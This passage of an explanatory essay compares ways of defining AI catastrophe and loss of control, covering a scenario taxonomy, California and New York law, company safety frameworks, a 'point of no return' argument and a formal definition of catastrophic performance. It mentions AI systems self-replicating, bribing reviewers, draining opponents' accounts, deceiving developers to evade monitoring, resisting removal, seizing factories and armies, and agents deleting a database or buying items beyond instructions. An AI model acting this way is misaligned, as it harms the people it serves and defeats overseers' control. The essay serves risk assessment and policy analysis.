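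Some of these dollar estimates are very rough. For the lockout, Stix and colleagues scaled up the damage from Hurricane Sandy in New York and New Jersey and from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico to estimate the cost if each had struck the entire country equally hard. This gave $1.28 trillion for Sandy and $25.4 trillion for Maria, and they used the average. The extinction estimate uses a value per life less than 1/200 of the official US value.

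The taxonomy has three classes. A Deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great harm and is difficult to contain, but people eventually contain it. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and the main example is extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They based it on the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, in which US security agencies decided which events were serious enough to matter to the whole nation. The assessment's threshold was $100 million in costs for an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues used the highest threshold and adjusted it for inflation. The $100 million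 threshold would have put the boundary at about $140 million.

They also point out that none of their scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion, and infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events. This is weak support for the boundary. People who write scenarios about future AI tend to choose dramatic ones, so they may have left out small incidents only because they didn't find them worth describing.

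Stix and colleagues plot costs on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for one dollar to 100 for $550 trillion. The trillion-dollar threshold is at 81, almost exactly midway between the Bounded class's lower boundary of $1.4 billion, at 62, and the top of the scale. At least eight of the 12 scenarios cost more than a trillion dollars.

Someone estimating the risk of disempowerment would want to divide such a wide class, but cost may be a poor way to do it. The least costly scenario in the table is also one of the most alarming. In it, an AI system hacks other computers to run copies of itself, pays people to approve its work without proper checks, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. The blackouts cost about 750 times as much, but the AI systems that cause them aim only to balance the grid.

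### One number for two questions

Scenario writers rarely say how long the harm would last, so Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They admit that the two are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for these scenarios. Longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do tend to cost more, which is some evidence for the link.

The graph then has two axes but only one measurement, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. It can't show cases where damage and persistence differ, which are the reason to have a second axis. A faulty update that cost $2 trillion in a day would score high for persistence even if engineers reversed it the next morning. An AI system that survived for years in backups and resisted every attempt to remove it, but did little harm, would score low. Yet that system would be more worrying for anyone concerned with disempowerment.

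Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment itself out of scope because its damage is too uncertain to estimate. They still include Carlsmith's argument on their graph. They quote his remark that extinction is one salient route to disempowering humans, and estimate the damage as that of extinction. They treat an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung the same way, with better reason, because Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's conclusion also covers futures in which billions of people live on without any say in what happens, and the taxonomy has no damage estimate for those.

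This seems inconsistent with the upper boundary, which Stix and colleagues place at existential catastrophe. They describe existential catastrophe as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. Permanent AI rule over a living population would fit that description.

The taxonomy is more useful for its intended purpose of helping officials prepare. A government can leave Deviations to companies and ordinary regulators and make emergency plans for anything larger. Judged by cost, the break-ins of 2026 were probably Deviations. Stix and colleagues warn that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse, and that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. An official who looked only at the class of each incident would miss both the early signs and the gradual loss.

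### Legal and company definitions

California's SB 53, in force since 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

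- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Misaligned power-seeking could fall under either of the last two. The law also covers people using an obedient model to build a weapon, a case Carlsmith sets aside. The law's definition of damage is narrower than most of those considered earlier. A fall in share prices doesn't count, and it is doubtful whether a closed factory's lost output would count as property.

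The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk in the same words as California's SB 53. New York's earlier threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that also set the figure at 100 people. Both states later halved the number of victims and kept the $1 billion figure. The text of SB 53 contains no reason for either number.

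AI companies use much higher thresholds in their own definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It counted only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

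| Threshold | People | Dollars | Must the harm come from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues, lower boundary | None given | About $1.4 billion | No explicit rule, but they price one scenario at a time |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Not stated |
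| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions | Not stated |
| Carlsmith | None given | More than $1 trillion | No, all misaligned power-seeking counts together |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10,000 is too few, 10 million is enough | $10 billion is too little, $10 trillion is enough | They classify one catastrophe at a time |

Thresholds that use both people and dollars imply different dollar values per victim. SB 53 equates one victim with $20 million of property damage. The draft with a threshold of 100 victims implied $10 million, which is much closer to the values US agencies use. The company definitions imply roughly $100 million.

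SB 53 also sets separate thresholds for deaths and property damage, joined by "or". An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both, although an economist who added a dollar value for the deaths to the property damage would put the total well over a billion dollars. Carlsmith's single total avoids this problem but requires deciding what a death is worth.

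### What counts as a single incident

The single-incident rule is the largest qualitative difference between the state laws and Carlsmith's premise. Because of this rule, the laws would not cover the 20,000 small failures described earlier.

The rule makes sense because a legal duty falls on a particular developer, who can examine its own model for what might go wrong but can't foresee what every other company's models will do. Also, if small losses were added together, almost any popular product would eventually cause a billion dollars in losses. A model with 500 million users would reach that total by costing each of them two dollars.

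Neither law defines "incident", and for AI systems that could be a serious gap. Suppose 100 copies of one model each rob a different bank of $20 million over a month. If the robberies count as one incident, the loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. If they count as 100 incidents, each loss is far below the threshold. The copies share a fault and perhaps a plan, which favours treating the robberies as one incident, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the victims, dates and decisions to steal were separate.

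One condition for tracking a category of risk in OpenAI's framework is that the harm would be immediately severe or could not feasibly be remedied. Slow harm can therefore meet this condition if it can't be undone. This is closer to what matters for disempowerment than a rule about incidents.

### Why a law needs a lower threshold

Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars is a thousand times the figure in the state laws. The figures serve different purposes, so the gap doesn't mean that Carlsmith and California disagree about how much damage should cause concern.

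SB 53's figure describes a danger that developers must look for in advance. The duties are fairly light. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report certain incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If these duties cost a developer $10 million a year, cutting the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point would justify them, regardless of anyone's view on extinction. A law with a trillion-dollar threshold would let developers ignore a model that could help someone kill 10,000 people.

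Like the $1 million threshold considered earlier, a billion-dollar threshold would barely lower the overall probability in Carlsmith's argument, because a billion dollars of damage by 2070 is close to certain if power-seeking systems are in use around the world.

Besides its billion-dollar threshold, the California law requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", usually within 15 days, and some of these involve far less harm. A loss of control that injures one person counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if it causes no harm, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 2026 break-ins showed that behaviour can be worrying long before the losses are large, so the deception clause may give better warning than any monetary threshold. It is also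 harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as deception and how much the risk has grown.

### How company thresholds differ in practice

A company needs to know whether a model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage early enough to prevent it. Most companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared these thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that companies had set them ad hoc, with little justification. The tests are often internal, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

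Their comparison of cyberattack thresholds shows that the companies differ widely. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model can remove existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Its "Critical" threshold, for models that can break into hardened targets on their own, has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anthropic had said that the right threshold was unclear, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy without setting one.

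Google DeepMind's threshold depends on a model's consequences, while OpenAI's depends on its abilities. A model that was very good at hacking, but that few attackers could get hold of, could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company can use such differences to defend weaker safeguards, which puts pressure on its rivals to weaken theirs.

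They propose translating the thresholds into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, this is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An estimator calculates the expected harm with and without the AI model and takes the difference. For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 20,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million a year. The estimator would then adjust this figure for how widely the company releases the model. Harm is likely to be lower if only approved customers have access, and higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

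Expected harm can be compared across companies, but SB 53 uses a different measure. An extra $200 million a year in expected harm could come from 200 thefts of $1 million, none of which would count under the law, or from a 10% chance of a single $2 billion attack, which would. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe their inputs as illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they conclude that there isn't yet enough evidence to set a number.

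They also cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the central figure, human criminals do $1 trillion of damage every two years. Like road crashes, cybercrime shows that an ordinary worldwide problem can do this much damage.

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues would base the threshold on whether AI progress has clearly departed from its earlier trend, rather than on damage, because faster research could make many different risks worse without causing any particular disaster. People could measure such a change before anyone was harmed. But rapid progress falls far short of disempowerment, and it would also happen in futures that turn out very well.

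### Losing control with no clear way back

A more direct measure is whether people still control the AI systems, but Stix and colleagues found that definitions of loss of control vary widely. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, the term applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", an ability they might quickly recover.

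The European definition, read literally, covers events that have already happened. A coding agent wiped a company's live database after someone told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent bought an item when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. Neither event meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people had no difficulty stopping the agents. Stix and colleagues doubt that the European code was meant to include such cases, since it classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the European market.

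The stricter definition tracks disempowerment much more closely than a dollar figure does. It would cover AI systems that had quietly taken control of factories and armies and refused to give them back, even if nothing had been damaged, and would exclude a $2 trillion software failure that engineers knew how to fix. Estimators also wouldn't need to put a dollar value on deaths or adjust for inflation.

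Loss of control falls short of disempowerment. In the lockout scenario that Stix and colleagues estimated would cost $13.3 trillion, people have no clear path to regaining control of the infrastructure, though they slowly do regain it. At the other extreme, a weak AI system might copy itself across the internet so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it, but do little harm. People would have permanently lost control of that one system while otherwise still running the world.

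Damage is usually easier to observe than a loss of control. People tend to notice a burnt-out transformer or an empty bank account, and insurers and statisticians know how to add up such losses. People can lose control of a system without noticing, because a system that would refuse an important order may follow every minor one. Engineers can test control by telling the system to shut down, but a system that complies when little is at stake might not comply when more is. Whether there is a "clear path" also depends partly on what people know. Experts could disagree about it for months while the system kept running, and a new discovery could then prove the pessimists wrong.

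Stix and colleagues suggest watching for an earlier condition, a "state of vulnerability". Society reaches it when AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and ability to cause loss of control if something triggers them to do so. Part of this is easy to check, since a company can list which systems its AI agents may enter and what they may do there. The rest requires judging what the agents could obtain without permission. A state of vulnerability could also last for decades without a disaster, so reaching it would be weaker evidence about the chance of disempowerment than an actual loss of control would be.

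### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the more pessimistic reviewers of Carlsmith's report, had already proposed a different milestone in a 2020 essay, *The date of AI takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people planning to reduce AI risk should care most about the point of no return, when they can no longer reduce it much. This might be the day somebody switches on an AI system that nobody can stop. It could also come years earlier, for instance if AI-generated persuasion had damaged public debate so badly that warnings had no effect.

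He made a related argument against using economic output to track AI progress, because the point of no return could come before growth speeds up. The same reasoning applies to damage, which could be close to zero when the last good opportunity to prevent a takeover passes.

The table applies three measures to four invented cases.

| Case | A trillion dollars of damage? | No clear path to regaining control? | Past the point of no return? |
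|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems block payments for a month, costing $2 trillion, and engineers then remove them | Yes | Perhaps, during that month | No |
| A weak system spreads across the internet and nobody can remove it | No | Yes, for that system | No |
| AI systems peacefully take over factories and armies and permanently refuse to return them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obedient AI systems spread propaganda that makes effective safety rules politically impossible, and a takeover follows years later | No | Not yet | Yes |

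In the last case, only Kokotajlo's measure shows the danger while the systems are still obedient. That makes it the best of the three for deciding when people need to act, but it is also the hardest to observe. Nobody could confirm that the point had passed without knowing what every remaining option would have achieved, and by then knowing would do little to help prevention. Two well-informed people could look at the same events and place the point ten years apart. Calculating a damage total is slow and contentious, but it concerns things that have happened.

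After the point of no return, people can no longer change the odds of disempowerment much, but disempowerment still isn't certain. If the risk was 30% when they lost their influence, it might stay near 30% until the outcome became clear.

### A definition without dollars

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a mathematical measure. Researchers usually compare an AI agent's results with the best possible ones, but an imperfect agent can still be very useful. Comparing them with the worst possible results doesn't work well either, because a malicious agent would do far worse than an equally capable agent of the kind people usually worry about, which does damage as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, as people harm animals when they clear a rainforest.

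They use two other reference points. The baseline value, V₀, is how well things are expected to go, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is how well they would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with those preferences. (Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states that comes from the simplest possible probability distribution and is independent of what the designer wants.) An agent with expected value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

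V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

At η = 0, the agent meets the threshold if it does no better than having no agent. At η = 1, it meets the threshold only if it undoes everything that made the world suit the designer better than an arbitrary arrangement would.

Marklund and colleagues work this out for a marker on a 48-by-48 grid. One randomly placed square is the best position for the marker, and another is the worst. Each turn, the designer earns up to 1 point for having the marker near the best square and loses up to 1 point for having it near the worst. Each turn's points count for 90% as much as the previous turn's. People have already brought the marker fairly close to the best square. Without an agent, they keep improving its position, with an 80% chance each turn of moving it one step closer.

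Leaving the marker where people had moved it would be worth about 4.1 points, and their further progress would add about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0 because the marker's path is unrelated to either special square. It is as likely to pass near the worst square as near the best, so gains and losses cancel. The condition becomes V ≤ 7.8 × (1 − η).

| Expected value with the agent | Highest degree of catastrophe it meets |
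|---|---|
| 9.0 | None, because the agent is an improvement |
| 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |

Losing points on a grid does little harm, so the paper uses an example from the computer game Minecraft to show why the drop deserves to be called catastrophic. A player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. If the computer filled the world with blocks at random, the result would almost certainly contain no buildings, and the orthogonal value is the value of such a world. That world would still be better than the player's worst case, which in the example is a city built by someone who likes giant spiders, because random blocks almost never form spiders either.

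Unlike a dollar threshold, a threshold on this scale doesn't become easier to cross as the economy grows, because the scale runs from what people would have had anyway to the loss of everything that suits them. Unlike most dollar totals, it can also count a peaceful takeover as damage, as long as the designer cares about humans staying in charge.

Nobody could use this definition to judge a real incident, though, because it requires a complete account of the designer's preferences and a forecast of how the world would have gone without the agent. Even a government with unlimited time could produce only a crude version of either. Marklund and colleagues intend the definition for proving theorems about when misaligned objectives lead to catastrophe, and in a theorem researchers can stipulate the preferences and the forecast.

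The definition also uses averages, which can hide the outcomes Carlsmith is worried about. Suppose an agent on the grid has a 90% chance of achieving 9 points and a 10% chance of achieving 0. Its expected value is 8.1, which is above the baseline of 7.8, so under the definition it isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though one deployment in ten would wipe out everything people had gained. Anyone who wanted the probability of that outcome would have to estimate it separately, as Carlsmith does with his fourth and fifth premises.

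The preferences in the formula are also the designer's. If a designer wanted to rule the world and built an agent that achieved this, the agent's performance would be excellent by this measure, regardless of the effect on everyone else.
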